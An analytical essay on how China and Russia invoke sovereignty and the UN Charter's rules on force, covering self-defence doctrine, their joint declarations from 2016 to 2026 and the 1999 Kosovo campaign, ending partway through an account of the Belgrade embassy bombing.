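# Chinese and Russian doctrines of sovereignty and the law on the use of force

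## The law on force and the language of sovereignty

The Charter of the United Nations (UN), the organisation's 1945 founding treaty, bars member states from using force against one another except in self-defence or when the Security Council authorises it. China and Russia, both permanent members of the Council, present themselves as defenders of the Charter, of the equal sovereignty of states and of the rule against interfering in another country's affairs. They have condemned Western uses of force from Kosovo in 1999 to Iran in 2026. Both have also fought wars that they called self-defence: China against India in 1962 and Vietnam in 1979, and Russia against Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2022.

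The argument now extends to artificial intelligence (AI). *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes states disabling a rival's AI program by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. Anyone defending such an attack in law would have to justify it under rules that date from 1945.

### The Charter's rule and its exceptions

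Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids every member the "threat or use of force" against another state's territory or political independence, or in any other way inconsistent with the UN's purposes. Article 2(1) bases the organisation on the "sovereign equality" of its members. Article 2(7) bars the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction. This limit applies to the UN, not to one state's dealings with another, and it does not prevent the Security Council from taking enforcement measures under Chapter VII.

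The Council's power to enforce comes from Chapter VII. Under Article 39, it determines whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then order measures short of force, such as cutting trade or communications (Article 41), or military action if it considers those measures inadequate (Article 42). Because a threat is enough, the Council can act against a danger well before it materializes, which most lawyers say a single state may not do.

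A Security Council decision under Chapter VII needs the votes of nine of the fifteen members, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can block it by voting against. Article 27 requires a party to a dispute to abstain from Council votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on enforcement. China and Russia can therefore veto any authorisation to use force against themselves, and a state that wanted to attack either of them would have to justify the attack as self-defence.

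Article 51 preserves "the inherent right of individual or collective self-defence if an armed attack occurs". A state needs no permission beforehand, but it must immediately report its measures to the Security Council. The right lasts only until the Council has done what is necessary to restore peace.

### When force becomes an armed attack

The Charter defines neither "use of force" nor "armed attack". Lawyers fill the gap from customary international law, the unwritten rules that bind states because states generally follow them and believe that the law requires it (*opinio juris*). The leading judgment on these rules came in a case that Nicaragua brought against the United States for mining Nicaraguan harbours and arming the contras, rebels at war with Nicaragua's government. The United States claimed to be defending El Salvador, then stayed away from the hearings on the merits. The International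 Court of Justice (1986), the UN's principal court, rejected that justification by twelve votes to three.

The judges separated "the most grave forms" of force, which amount to an armed attack, from lesser ones. An assault by regular troops across a border can qualify. So can sending armed bands, if the "scale and effects" of the operation would have made it an armed attack, and not "a mere frontier incident", had a regular army carried it out. Giving rebels weapons or logistical support is not an armed attack, though it may still be an unlawful use of force or an unlawful intervention. This distinction matters a great deal for sabotage, because a state can suffer unlawful force that is not grave enough to give it a right of self-defence. In that case, its allies may not use force on its behalf. The Court expressly left undecided what the victim itself might do.

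However, Gill and Ducheine (2013), in *Anticipatory Self-Defense in the Cyber Context*, treat a series of minor attacks as a single armed attack if the same attacker strikes the same target and the incidents are reasonably connected in place and time. This view would appeal to a government in a border dispute, which can cite months of skirmishes and present its own offensive as a response to them.

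A state that has suffered an armed attack may use force in self-defence only if that force is necessary and proportionate. Force is necessary only if there is no feasible alternative. It is proportionate if it is limited to what it takes to repel the attack and prevent more from the same source, and it need not match the attack in weapons or casualties. Gill and Ducheine write that a warship that comes under fire from a missile battery on shore may defend itself and knock out the battery. A full-scale invasion would justify a war to defeat the invader. Gill and Ducheine also require immediacy, which separates self-defence from armed reprisal. A state may take time to identify its attacker, consult allies and move its forces, but it may not punish an attack that is long over.

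### Three readings of self-defence

The sharpest disagreement is about timing. Suppose two neighbouring states, A and B, are on bad terms. B starts to build a factory for missiles that could reach A's capital, and the first missile will be ready in two years. Two years later, the missiles are on their launchers and fuelled, and A intercepts an order to fire them at dawn, which B then carries out.

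On the strict reading of Article 51, A may use force only after B has attacked. Before that, it can arm itself, disperse its forces and go to the Security Council. Those who accept anticipatory self-defence would let A hit the launchers during the night if its evidence is good and nothing short of force would stop the launch. Bombing the factory two years earlier, when B had no missiles and might never have used any, would be preventive force, which they would not allow. In Middle East Eye's *Are the US–Israeli strikes on Iran justified under international law?* (2026), the international law professor Marko Milanovic sets out these three positions and reports that virtually all states and legal experts reject the preventive one.

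Suppose instead that the intercepted order sets the attack for five weeks' time, but tonight B will load the missiles onto submarines that A cannot track. The attack is not imminent in time, but B has decided on it and can carry it out, and tonight is A's last chance to stop it. Milanovic describes both a strict temporal sense of imminence and a broader causal one, which combines the attacker's intent and capability with the victim's last chance to defend itself. The causal test still requires intent, because otherwise it would allow preventive force against almost any weapons program that looks easier to destroy now than later.

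Gill and Ducheine defend the anticipatory reading. They argue that Article 51, by calling the right of self-defence "inherent", preserved the customary right as it existed in 1945, which already covered imminent attacks. Their main precedent is the *Caroline* affair of 1837, when British forces destroyed an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. In the correspondence that followed, the American secretary of state said Britain had to show a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming and leaving no choice of means and no moment for deliberation". The war crimes tribunals at Nuremberg and Tokyo both used this formula. The Tokyo judges accepted the Dutch declaration of war on Japan in December 1941 as defensive, although Japan did not begin operations against the Dutch East Indies until 11 January 1942. The Nuremberg judges rejected Germany's plea that it had invaded Norway to forestall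 the Allies, because the evidence pointed to other motives.

Opponents start from the text, which sets the condition "if an armed attack occurs". Several leading scholars also discount precedents from the nineteenth century, when states could lawfully resort to war. According to Milanovic, some states, especially in the Global South, reject self-defence even against imminent attacks. Gill and Ducheine put the burden of proof on those who think the law has changed since 1945, and much of their case depends on that choice. They also stress that no international court has ever ruled out anticipatory self-defence. This is true, but it is weaker support than it seems. In 1986 the International Court of Justice gave no view on imminent attacks because neither side had raised the issue.

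Lawyers who agree on how to read the law can still disagree about a particular case. Milanovic found the American and Israeli strikes on Iran of 28 February 2026 unlawful even on the broadest understanding of imminence. One contributor to the Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law* concluded that Israel's earlier strikes met the imminence test, relying in part on intelligence that Israel said it had. Inconsistent use of the word "preemptive" adds to the confusion. Gill and Ducheine use it as a synonym for anticipatory, while Israel's defence minister applied it to the February strikes, although Milanovic saw no imminent attack to anticipate.

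### Intervention and countermeasures

A state can wrong another without using force. The International Court of Justice found in 1986 that the rule of non-intervention is part of customary law, although the Charter does not state it as such. To breach the rule, an act must bear on a matter that the target state is entitled to decide freely, such as its political, economic, social and cultural system or its foreign policy. The act must also be coercive, and the Court called coercion the "very essence" of the offence. Armed support for another country's rebels is plainly a breach, but public criticism of its industrial policy is not, because it coerces nobody. The Court also found no general right to intervene on behalf of an opposition whose cause seemed worthy.

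A state may take countermeasures, acts that would otherwise be illegal, only in response to another state's breach of an international obligation. The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions in its commentary on state responsibility. The injured state must demand that the other state comply and offer to negotiate. The countermeasure must target only that state, be proportionate, involve no force, and be reversible as far as possible, since its purpose is to make the offender comply and not to punish it. Freezing a government's assets can satisfy these conditions. An embargo that violates no treaty does not have to meet them, and lawyers call an unfriendly but lawful act of that kind retorsion.

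A state that takes countermeasures breaks the law itself if it was wrong about the original breach. The doctrine is a poor fit for sabotage of a foreign technology program, because there is no breach to answer unless the program violates some obligation. Countermeasures are also supposed to be reversible where possible, as an asset freeze is, and wrecking a machine is not.

### Sovereignty in Chinese and Soviet usage

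China's standing formula on these questions is the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence, which first appeared in a 1954 agreement with India about trade with Tibet, eight years before the two countries went to war. The official list, given by the state news agency Xinhua in *Xi's speech at conference marking 70th anniversary of Five Principles* (2024), calls on states to respect one another's sovereignty and territory, refrain from aggression, stay out of one another's internal affairs, deal as equals to the benefit of both sides, and coexist in peace. President Xi Jinping (2024), in *Carrying Forward the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence*, called their launch an "epoch-making achievement" in international relations. The principles overlap heavily with Article 2 of the Charter but are much vaguer, with no definition of aggression, no clause on self-defence and no procedure. In the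 official wording, four of the five contain the word "mutual", which leaves a government room to argue that the other side violated them first.

Moscow's stress on sovereign equality dates back to the Soviet Union, which repeatedly violated the principle. In 1933 the Soviet foreign minister, Maxim Litvinov, promoted a treaty definition of aggression under which no political, military or economic consideration could excuse an invasion. The Soviet Union's western neighbours joined the treaty, but by the summer of 1940 it had taken territory from all of them by force or threat. In the 1960s Soviet diplomats pressed the UN to codify the principles of "peaceful coexistence". Their effort contributed to the General Assembly's 1970 declaration on friendly relations, one of the texts on which the International Court of Justice relied in 1986. Yet the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, and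 *Pravda*, the Communist Party's newspaper, justified the invasion by arguing that a socialist country's sovereignty could not override the interests of the socialist bloc. Post-Soviet Russia dropped the ideology but kept the language of equality. Vladimir Putin told the Munich Security Conference in 2007 that the use of force is legitimate only with the UN's approval.

### How much a statement proves

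Most of what governments say about force is not a legal claim. American officials had at times justified interventions by pointing to a country's ideology or the level of its armaments. The International Court of Justice classed these justifications as "statements of international policy" because the United States had pleaded only self-defence as a legal ground, and the Court would not attribute to states legal views they did not advance themselves. The same caution applies to Chinese and Russian statements, since a foreign ministry can call an air strike reckless without indicating how it interprets Article 51 of the UN Charter.

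A letter to the Security Council under Article 51 deserves the most weight, because in it a government has to give a legal ground to the body with power to act on the matter. The Court thought that the absence of a letter might also indicate whether a state was itself convinced that it was acting in self-defence. Votes at the UN come next, and they are best read with the speeches that explain them. The United States, for example, voted for a 1965 declaration against intervention but described it as "only a statement of political intention".

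A spokesman's remark at a press briefing is official but often hasty, and in China's case the level at which a statement is issued matters as much as its wording. Godwin and Miller (2013), in *China’s Forbearance Has Limits*, describe how Beijing issues increasingly serious protests, authoritative press commentaries and leaders' statements as a crisis deepens, first to deter an opponent and then to justify force if deterrence fails. China uses such statements to influence the dispute, but they are also evidence of what it thinks the law is. According to the Court's summary of *Case Concerning the Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*, an official's words are generally strongest as evidence of fact when they admit something unfavourable to the official's own state.

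Military textbooks and scholarly articles are weaker evidence of a state's legal position. A textbook can show how officers learn to judge who struck first, which may matter more in a crisis than diplomats' statements, but it is not a legal claim addressed to other states. Even if a professor is close to the foreign ministry, the ministry can disown the professor's article without consequence.

The Court held that when a state appears to break a rule but defends itself by citing an exception within that rule, its defence confirms the rule, whether or not the exception applies. China and Russia have therefore not repealed Article 2(4) by fighting wars and justifying them as self-defence. A claim to a new right to use force, however, could start to change the law if other states came to share it. Two governments cannot change customary law alone, because their shared opinion about a rule, unlike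 a treaty between them, is not enough to establish it without the general practice of states.

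## The joint declarations on international law, 2016 to 2026

On 25 June 2016, during a visit by Putin to Beijing, the Chinese and Russian foreign ministers signed the Declaration on the Promotion of International Law, which sets out their shared view of international law in ten short paragraphs. The two governments reaffirmed it in Moscow on 8 May 2025 in a new declaration of twenty-four paragraphs, this time signing for their states and not just for their foreign ministries. Neither text is a treaty, and Anderson (2016), in *Text of Russia-China Joint Declaration on Promotion and Principles of International Law*, points out that the first has no footnotes or legal citations. The two governments still wanted other states to read the 2016 text, and they submitted it to the United Nations with a letter that bears the document numbers of both the General Assembly and the Security Council (United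 Nations, *Letter dated 8 July 2016*, 2016).

### Why the two governments wrote it

In 2016 both governments were accused of breaking the international law they were promoting. Russia had annexed Crimea two years earlier. China was building artificial islands in the South China Sea and refusing to take part in an arbitration that the Philippines had brought over Chinese claims there. An analysis quoted by the American Society of International Law (ASIL) calls their joint declaration "a defensive political document" meant to counter these accusations. To Anderson, some parts of it seemed to justify what the two countries were doing in the South China Sea and Ukraine, and others seemed to build a case against the United States and its allies.

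Brunk (2016), in *China, Russia, and International Law*, matches individual clauses to disputes. In one clause, the two governments insist that states must settle disputes only by means they have agreed on, which Brunk connects to China's complaint that the Philippines went to arbitration before exhausting diplomacy. The clause on sanctions responds in part to European and US measures against Russia over Ukraine. The call for consistent application of the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea is partly a criticism of the United States, which never joined the convention but invokes parts of it as customary law.

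The declaration names none of these disputes, so any link between them and its clauses is inferred from wording and timing. The timing is suggestive, since the UN published the letter on 12 July 2016, the day the arbitrators ruled largely in favour of the Philippines. But the clause on force is hard to read as a defence of anything Russia was doing, because it has no exceptions.

### The clause on force

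In 2016 China and Russia reaffirmed that states must refrain from the threat or use of force in violation of the UN Charter, and said that they "therefore condemn unilateral military interventions". The sentence adds no exceptions, so taken literally it covers every intervention that a state undertakes on its own authority, even one in self-defence. The word "therefore" narrows this a little, because if the two governments condemn interventions for violating the Charter, they presumably do not mean the ones that comply with it.

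The *Joint Declaration of the People’s Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) repeats the sentence with an addition that removes the doubt. The two governments now condemn only interventions "not based on individual or collective self-defense or Security Council resolutions" under Chapter VII.

On paper, this permits nothing that the Charter did not already permit, but it changes how a government can answer an accusation of intervention. Under the 2016 wording, the government had to deny that its operation was a unilateral intervention or rely on the word "therefore". Under the 2025 wording, it can admit that it acted alone and claim self-defence. The clause sets no test for that claim. It does not mention an armed attack, imminence, necessity or proportionality, and it does not say who decides whether an operation is really "based on" self-defence.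 So China can sign the clause alongside Russia, which calls its invasion of Ukraine self-defence, without endorsing that claim or condemning the invasion.

Opponents of China and Russia can also invoke the exemption for self-defence. If the United States calls an air strike self-defence, China and Russia cannot argue that it was unlawful just because it was unilateral. They have to show that the self-defence claim fails by arguing about who attacked whom and what else could have been done.

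The clause does not exempt humanitarian intervention, or the destruction of a dangerous weapons program before it threatens anyone. A government that wanted to do either would have to present it as self-defence or get a Security Council resolution. The clause also does not exempt intervention by invitation, which was Russia's justification for its operations in Syria, although an operation that the host government has asked for is arguably not unilateral.

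The 2025 declaration gives no reason for adding the exemption, so the explanations here are inferences. The most mundane is that somebody corrected a badly drafted sentence, since the literal meaning of the 2016 clause contradicted Article 51. Russia's circumstances had also changed. In 2016 Moscow still denied having regular troops in eastern Ukraine, and an unqualified condemnation of intervention caused it little difficulty. By 2025 it was openly fighting a war that it justified as self-defence. China describes its wars of 1962 and 1979 as self-defensive counterattacks and would want to be able to describe another war the same way. It needs the exemption less for Taiwan, which it treats as an internal matter outside the rule on force between states.

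These explanations are compatible, and the text gives no reason to prefer one. The new wording was probably deliberate, however, because the two governments used it again in May 2026.

### Interference, sanctions and foreign law

The clause on non-intervention also changed, but in the opposite direction. In 2016 the two governments condemned interference in a state's internal affairs "with the aim of forging change of legitimate governments". In 2025 they condemned any interference, "in particular" when it has that aim, which made regime change the main example of interference rather than part of its definition. Neither version includes the International Court of Justice's requirement of coercion, so under the 2025 wording even public criticism of a country's policies might count as interference.

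Brunk thought the 2016 clause might refer to Libya. The Security Council authorised force there in 2011, and China and Russia later objected that Western governments had used the authorisation to help overthrow Muammar Qaddafi. Brunk also noticed that the word "legitimate" leaves a question open, because a state that wants a foreign leader gone can say that the leader never lawfully held office. Russia said much the same about the government that took power in Kyiv in 2014, so the word is useful to Russia as well as to the United States.

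China and Russia treat sanctions similarly. In 2016 they gave "unilateral sanctions" as an example of double standards. In 2025 they listed sovereign equality, state immunity and non-interference as rules that such sanctions may break, and added "long-arm jurisdiction", China's usual term for American laws that reach foreign companies' dealings abroad. But in both declarations they condemn only sanctions that violate international law, so they can still impose their own sanctions and call them lawful retorsion or countermeasures.

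Both declarations also treat the extraterritorial application of national law as intervention when it does not conform to international law. Brunk connects this position to the treaties that Western powers made with China under the Qing dynasty, which exempted foreigners in China from Chinese courts. That history explains the resentment of extraterritorial laws better than it supports the legal claim. A law that punishes foreign firms for trading with a third country may exceed the enacting state's jurisdiction, but it meets the Court's test for intervention only if it also coerces another government, which depends on the case.

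The passage on immunity, the rule that shields states, their property and their officials from foreign courts, grew the most, from one paragraph in 2016 to three. The two governments now specifically mention central bank property, and each promises not to help other states or international bodies prosecute its partner's nationals in violation of accepted international law. By 2025 Western governments had frozen Russia's central bank reserves, and the International Criminal Court (ICC) had issued a warrant for Putin's arrest. Russia appears to have contributed these additions, and China the paragraphs on consent to arbitration and the law of the sea.

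### Who gets to interpret the law

According to both declarations, states have a right to take part in the "making of, interpreting and applying international law on an equal footing". Brunk takes this to mean that Western states may not make or change rules without the rest of the world. The likely targets were a right to democracy, parts of human rights law and the responsibility to protect, the doctrine that outsiders may have to act when a government fails to protect its people from mass atrocities.

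This is mostly right as a description of customary law, and it applies equally to readings that only China and Russia hold. In 2025 they also called for the "uniform interpretation" of UN treaties, which is hard to reconcile with an equal right to interpret them. Uniformity requires someone to choose between conflicting readings, but under the same declaration every means of settling disputes depends on the consent of the states involved. China and Russia can therefore insist on a uniform reading without accepting a judge who might reject theirs.

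The 2025 text is the first of the two declarations to attack the "rules-based order" by name. In it, China and Russia oppose actions that harm other countries' rights under a "false pretense" of upholding that order. In May 2026 they added that rules made by "a narrow circle of states" should not replace generally recognised international law. They object that these rules, unlike a treaty, have no text or list of parties that anyone can look up, so a few governments can decide for themselves what the order requires and when it applies to them. They have in mind cases such as American reliance on parts of a law of the sea convention that the United States has not joined.

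Western governments reply that the phrase includes the Charter. Antony Blinken, then the American secretary of state, said in a May 2022 speech on China that the order's founding documents include the UN Charter and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. These governments also reply that their accusers break the Charter. *Putin and Xi signed “multipolar world” declaration*, published by the Ukrainian outlet Euromaidan Press, makes this point about the May 2026 text, which calls for respect for every state's sovereignty and territorial integrity while Russia violates Ukraine's.

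Blinken's answer does not fully meet the objection, because Beijing and Moscow object only to the parts of the order that Western governments add to the Charter. The charge of hypocrisy is accurate, but it does not establish what the additional rules are or who agreed to them. China and Russia have a decent argument when a Western government appeals to the order to excuse force that the Charter does not permit, but a poor one over Ukraine, where their critics can rely on Article 2(4) itself.

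### Artificial intelligence in the 2025 text

The 2016 declaration does not mention AI. In 2025 the two governments opposed the use of information technologies, "in particular artificial intelligence", to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation, intervene in other countries' internal affairs and social systems, or endanger their sovereignty. They added that AI systems should be "based on applicable international law, in particular the Charter".

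This clause treats AI as a means of intervention and does not deal with attacks on the laboratories and data centres that produce it. Other paragraphs would be relevant to such attacks. In one, China and Russia accept that the Charter applies to information and communications technology, which makes it hard for either to argue that cyber operations fall outside the rule on force. In another, they affirm each country's right to choose its own path of development. The declaration also seeks specific protection for objects in outer space by promoting the two countries' draft treaty against the use of force against them, but they proposed nothing comparable for computing facilities.

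### The statements of May 2026

Putin returned to Beijing on 19 and 20 May 2026, a few days after US President Donald Trump's visit. Xi and Putin signed a long joint statement on their partnership, and the two governments issued a shorter one on a multipolar world, according to the official list of documents in Hubei Daily (2026), a Chinese provincial newspaper. In the long statement, they reaffirmed the 2025 declaration and repeated its exemptions for self-defence and Security Council authorisation, according to the English summary in Friends of Socialist China's *China and Russia agree joint statement on Further Strengthening Comprehensive Strategic Cooperation*.

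This time they were much more specific about what they condemned. Dawn's *US-Israel war on Iran breaks international law* (2026) quotes the Kremlin's version of the statement, which lists "treacherous military strikes", negotiations used as cover for preparing them, the assassination of leaders and the "brazen kidnapping of national leaders for trial". The two presidents called these acts gross violations of the Charter's purposes and principles. The passage names no country, but Lozinskaya (2026), of the Asia Society Policy Institute, reads it as an allusion to Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, whom American forces had seized in Caracas on 3 January and taken to New York, and it is hard to think of another leader who fits. Elsewhere in the statement, according to a summary by TASS, the Russian state news agency, the two governments explicitly called the American and Israeli strikes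 on Iran illegal.

They also condemned plans by nuclear powers and their allies for "preemptive and preventive missile strikes" to disarm an opponent or kill its leadership. The statement does not define "preemptive" or "preventive", but both words seem to cover hitting an enemy's forces before they fire. The passage concerns missiles stationed close to another nuclear power's territory, and the two governments object mainly on strategic grounds, calling such plans destabilising. It can hardly be read as a legal position on anticipatory self-defence, but it would embarrass either government if that government later defended its own disarming first strike.

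The statement applies two standards to economic measures. China and Russia condemn unilateral sanctions, but they say that a state may take countermeasures in accordance with international law if others freeze or seize its assets. They also accuse unnamed countries of suppressing other countries' technological development, and they oppose the use of AI as a "geopolitical tool" for preserving hegemony. These last two objections concern export controls and similar restrictions more than force.

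The shorter declaration is vaguer and has no clause on self-defence. Its central idea about security, which the two governments call "indivisible" security, is that no state may protect itself at another's expense. The two governments also oppose the expansion of military alliances and ask for attention to the "root causes" of conflicts, according to an English translation of the Kremlin text reproduced in Lottaz (2026), *Russia & China issue Declaration on Multipolarity*. None of this is in the Charter. A state may feel less secure when its neighbour joins an alliance, but joining an alliance is not an armed attack. *A Strategic Partnership with Borders* (2025), a study by the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), says that Russia has used the idea of indivisible security to justify its aggression against Ukraine.

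The Chinese and Russian versions differ slightly. The Chinese title, in the bilingual text in Sinocism's *Joint Statement of the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation*, refers to "advocating" multipolarity, while the Russian title, in translation, refers to its "establishment". Where the Chinese text has "unilateral coercion", the Russian has "unilateral forceful approaches". Some of these differences may come from translation, so it would be unwise to infer much from them.

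The two countries differ more over territory. In the long statement, Russia supports the measures that China takes to achieve "national reunification" with Taiwan. PISM read similar wording in earlier joint statements as acceptance of possible Chinese military action. China is more guarded in its support for Russia. It backs Russia's "sovereignty and territorial integrity" without saying where Russian territory ends, the question at issue in the war in Ukraine. Lozinskaya notes that Beijing stopped short of supporting the Russian offensive and said it still favoured a diplomatic solution.

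These declarations also do not reliably restrain the governments that sign them. According to PISM, the two leaders declared in March 2023 that nuclear powers should not deploy nuclear weapons abroad. Within days, Russia was arranging to station some in Belarus, and China made no significant protest.

### October and November 2026

The Chinese and Russian prime ministers, Li Qiang and Mikhail Mishustin, again invoked sovereignty in their October communiqué, published in Chinese as Xinhua's *中俄总理第三十一次定期会晤联合公报* (2026). It refers to the friendship treaty that the two countries signed in 2001 and extended in May. Under the treaty, neither country may use or threaten force against the other or put economic pressure on it. The treaty is binding, unlike the declarations, but it protects only China and Russia. The prime ministers also agreed to regulate AI with respect for national sovereignty, each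 country under its own laws.

On 19 November, Xi, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen and issued a joint declaration of just four points. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text. The three leaders promised to reform the UN and to increase supplies of refined fuel. They called state consent and the immunity of officials "of paramount importance" and warned the ICC not to abuse its jurisdiction. They also reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and agreed to hold talks on nuclear risks.

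Apart from its sentence on nuclear war, the declaration contains nothing on the use of force. It does not mention sovereignty, non-intervention, self-defence or sanctions. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, observes that the declaration also names no current war, although Putin and Trump had both raised Ukraine at the meeting.

Croucher also contrasts the immunity clause with the capture of Maduro, who is asking an American judge to dismiss the charges on the ground that heads of state are immune. The US government replies that it stopped recognising Maduro as president in 2019. If a government can remove a leader's immunity by withdrawing recognition, the principle protects only the leaders that government chooses to recognise. The 2016 and 2025 declarations have the same weakness because they refer to "legitimate" governments.

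Six months earlier, Xi and Putin had called the kidnapping of national leaders a gross violation of the UN Charter. In Shenzhen they settled for a general statement on immunity that Trump, who had ordered Maduro's capture, was willing to sign. It is harder to explain why the Shenzhen text does not mention the use of force. The 2025 formula was available, and because it exempts self-defence, Trump could have signed it without conceding anything about Iran. Perhaps Beijing and Moscow did not want to give Washington that legal cover, or perhaps nobody wanted a legal argument in a four-point text about peace. The omission did not withdraw what China and Russia had said about the use of force in May.

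## NATO's Kosovo campaign and the bombing of China's embassy, 1999

On 24 March 1999 the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), the American-led military alliance, began bombing the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia without the Security Council's authorisation. NATO governments said they were protecting the ethnic Albanians of Kosovo, a Serbian province within Yugoslavia, from the Yugoslav government. The campaign lasted 78 days. On the night of 7 May an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the Yugoslav capital, and killed three people.

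Beijing and Moscow have cited the campaign ever since. In March 2024, China's delegate told the Council that "the impact of that war is far from over", according to a United Nations summary.

### Why NATO said it could act

Slobodan Milosevic, the Yugoslav president, had revoked Kosovo's autonomy about ten years before NATO's campaign. By Britain's count, the fighting had killed more than 2,000 people since March 1998 and driven over 300,000 from their homes. The Security Council responded with three resolutions. One of them, resolution 1199, demanded a ceasefire under Chapter VII and passed by fourteen votes to none, with Russia voting for it and China abstaining, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Demands All Parties End Hostilities and Maintain a Ceasefire* (1998). Belgrade then agreed to limit its forces in Kosovo and admit observers, but NATO governments accused it of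 breaking those promises. In March 1999 Belgrade refused to sign a peace agreement that the Kosovar Albanians had accepted, objecting that it would let foreign troops occupy Yugoslav territory.

Britain made the most explicit legal argument. The UN Security Council's *3988th Meeting* (1999) records the debate of 24 March, in which the British ambassador called the bombing legal as "an exceptional measure to prevent an overwhelming humanitarian catastrophe". The ambassador said that there was convincing evidence the catastrophe was imminent, that every means short of force had failed, and that NATO would use the minimum force necessary. These conditions resemble those for anticipatory self-defence, but Britain did not face an imminent attack, and the Charter has no exception for using force to protect another country's population.

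The Netherlands and France relied more on the Council's own resolutions. The Council had found a threat to the peace and made demands that Belgrade had not met, so the Dutch ambassador rejected the claim that the bombing was unilateral. But finding a threat does not authorise anyone to use force, and resolution 1199 had left it to the Council to consider further measures. The ambassador partly conceded this by blaming the lack of a specific authorisation on "one or two permanent members' rigid interpretation" of domestic jurisdiction.

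The United States used both arguments. Its representative called the bombing "justified and necessary", which is not quite a claim that it was lawful. Yugoslavia claimed self-defence, citing Article 51, but none of the five NATO governments on the Council did.

### The Russian and Chinese objections

Sergei Lavrov, Russia's representative and later its foreign minister, argued mainly from the text of the Charter. He cited Article 2(4), Article 24, which gives the Council primary responsibility for peace, and Article 53, which bars regional organisations from enforcement action without the Council's authorisation. Under Article 103, a member's duties under the Charter also override its duties under any other treaty, including NATO's. Lavrov then quoted the General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression, under which no consideration, "political, economic, military or otherwise", can justify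 aggression. Litvinov had promoted much the same rule in 1933.

Lavrov also predicted that the bombing would cause a humanitarian disaster of its own. By May the Dutch ambassador accepted that there were many more refugees than before, but said that no civilised government could have foreseen how ferociously Belgrade would drive people out.

When Russia and China were accused of blocking the Council, Lavrov replied that nobody had proposed a resolution authorising force, or even discussed one with Russia in the corridors. The correction was fair, but he did not say that Russia would have let such a resolution pass.

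President Boris Yeltsin called NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia "open aggression" and reserved the right to take military measures if the conflict grew, but the steps he ordered were diplomatic. Russia cut short its prime minister's visit to the United States, recalled its chief military representative to NATO and suspended its part in the alliance's partnership programme.

China's ambassador, Qin Huasun, who was presiding over the Security Council that month, made two objections that were not fully consistent. He said that only the Council could decide whether a situation threatened international peace and act on it. But he also called Kosovo an internal matter for the parties in Yugoslavia to settle among themselves, and opposed interference "under whatever pretext or in whatever form". The Council had already found a threat to peace in Kosovo, in a resolution China did not veto, so the matter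 was no longer purely internal.

The argument about the Security Council's authority is enough to support China's case against NATO, but the argument about internal affairs is more useful for understanding China's motives. *Chinese Embassy Bombing in Belgrade* (Dumbaugh 2000), a study for the US Congress, describes Chinese press accounts that compared separatism in Kosovo with separatism in Tibet, Xinjiang and Taiwan. Beijing had reason to worry about a precedent for outsiders to bomb a government over its treatment of a breakaway province.

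### The vote of 26 March

Two days into the bombing, Russia, Belarus and India asked the Security Council to demand an immediate end to it. The United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Demand for Cessation of Use of Force* (1999) gives the text of their draft, S/1999/328. The draft called NATO's "unilateral use of force" a flagrant violation of Articles 2(4), 24 and 53 of the UN Charter, declared it a threat to international peace and security, and invoked Chapter VII.

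Only Russia, China and Namibia voted for the draft, and twelve members voted against. Seven of these were outside NATO: Argentina, Bahrain, Brazil, Gabon, Gambia, Malaysia and Slovenia. Miller (1999), in *Russia's Move To End Strikes Loses*, reported that the scale of the defeat surprised many diplomats. India blamed the defeat on three vetoes, but Canada replied that nobody had cast one, since a permanent member's vote against a draft is a veto only if the draft has nine votes in favour.

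NATO governments could reasonably take the result as political support, but it did not make the bombing lawful, because rejecting a condemnation does not authorise force. The speeches in the UN Security Council's *3989th Meeting* (1999) show that several members had narrower reasons for voting no. Malaysia said that force should have the Council's approval, but objected that the draft ignored what Yugoslav forces were doing in Kosovo. Bahrain thought that the draft would encourage "ethnic cleansing". Slovenia would have preferred an authorisation, and argued that the Council's responsibility for peace was primary but not exclusive. India pointed out that China, Russia and India, which all opposed the bombing, represented half of humanity.

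The Independent International Commission on Kosovo, set up on Sweden's initiative, reached the best-known verdict in 2000. According to the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, the commission found the intervention illegal, because the Security Council had not approved it beforehand, but legitimate, because diplomatic options had run out. The commission did not recommend a repeat. It drew from Kosovo "a valuable lesson of skepticism and caution" and said the law on using force to defend human rights urgently needed clarifying.

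By this verdict, Russia and China were right about the law. The verdict adds a moral judgment, which is no defence under Article 2(4) and which any government can make in its own favour. Russia later cited Kosovo as a precedent for its actions in Georgia and Ukraine. The responsibility to protect was partly an attempt to bring humanitarian interventions back under the Security Council's authority.

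A government that attacked a foreign AI program to avert a catastrophe could use Britain's argument with few changes. Lavrov and Qin's objection, that only the Security Council may authorise such force, would apply even if the danger were real.

### How American bombs hit the embassy

Under Secretary of State Thomas Pickering presented an unusually detailed American explanation in Beijing in June, and the U.S. State Department published the text as *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (1999). He said the intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms procurement agency, at 2 Bulevar Umetnosti in New Belgrade. American officers had the street address but not the coordinates that a guided bomb needs, and none of their three maps showed the building.

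An intelligence officer in Washington tried to locate the headquarters using known addresses on a parallel street about a mile away, wrongly assuming that both streets used the same numbering. This method led to the Chinese embassy, about 300 metres from the real headquarters. Military databases still placed the embassy in Old Belgrade, which it had left in 1996, so checking the coordinates against the list of protected buildings did not reveal the mistake. Another intelligence officer suspected that the target was the wrong building and tried to warn colleagues, but because of missed phone calls and a lack of follow-up, the doubts did not reach senior commanders. Around midnight on 7 May, a B-2 bomber from Missouri dropped five 2,000-pound satellite-guided bombs on the embassy.

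The bombs killed three journalists: Shao Yunhuan of Xinhua, Xu Xinghu of the newspaper *Guangming Daily*, and Xu's wife, Zhu Ying. Counts of the injured range from 20 to 27.

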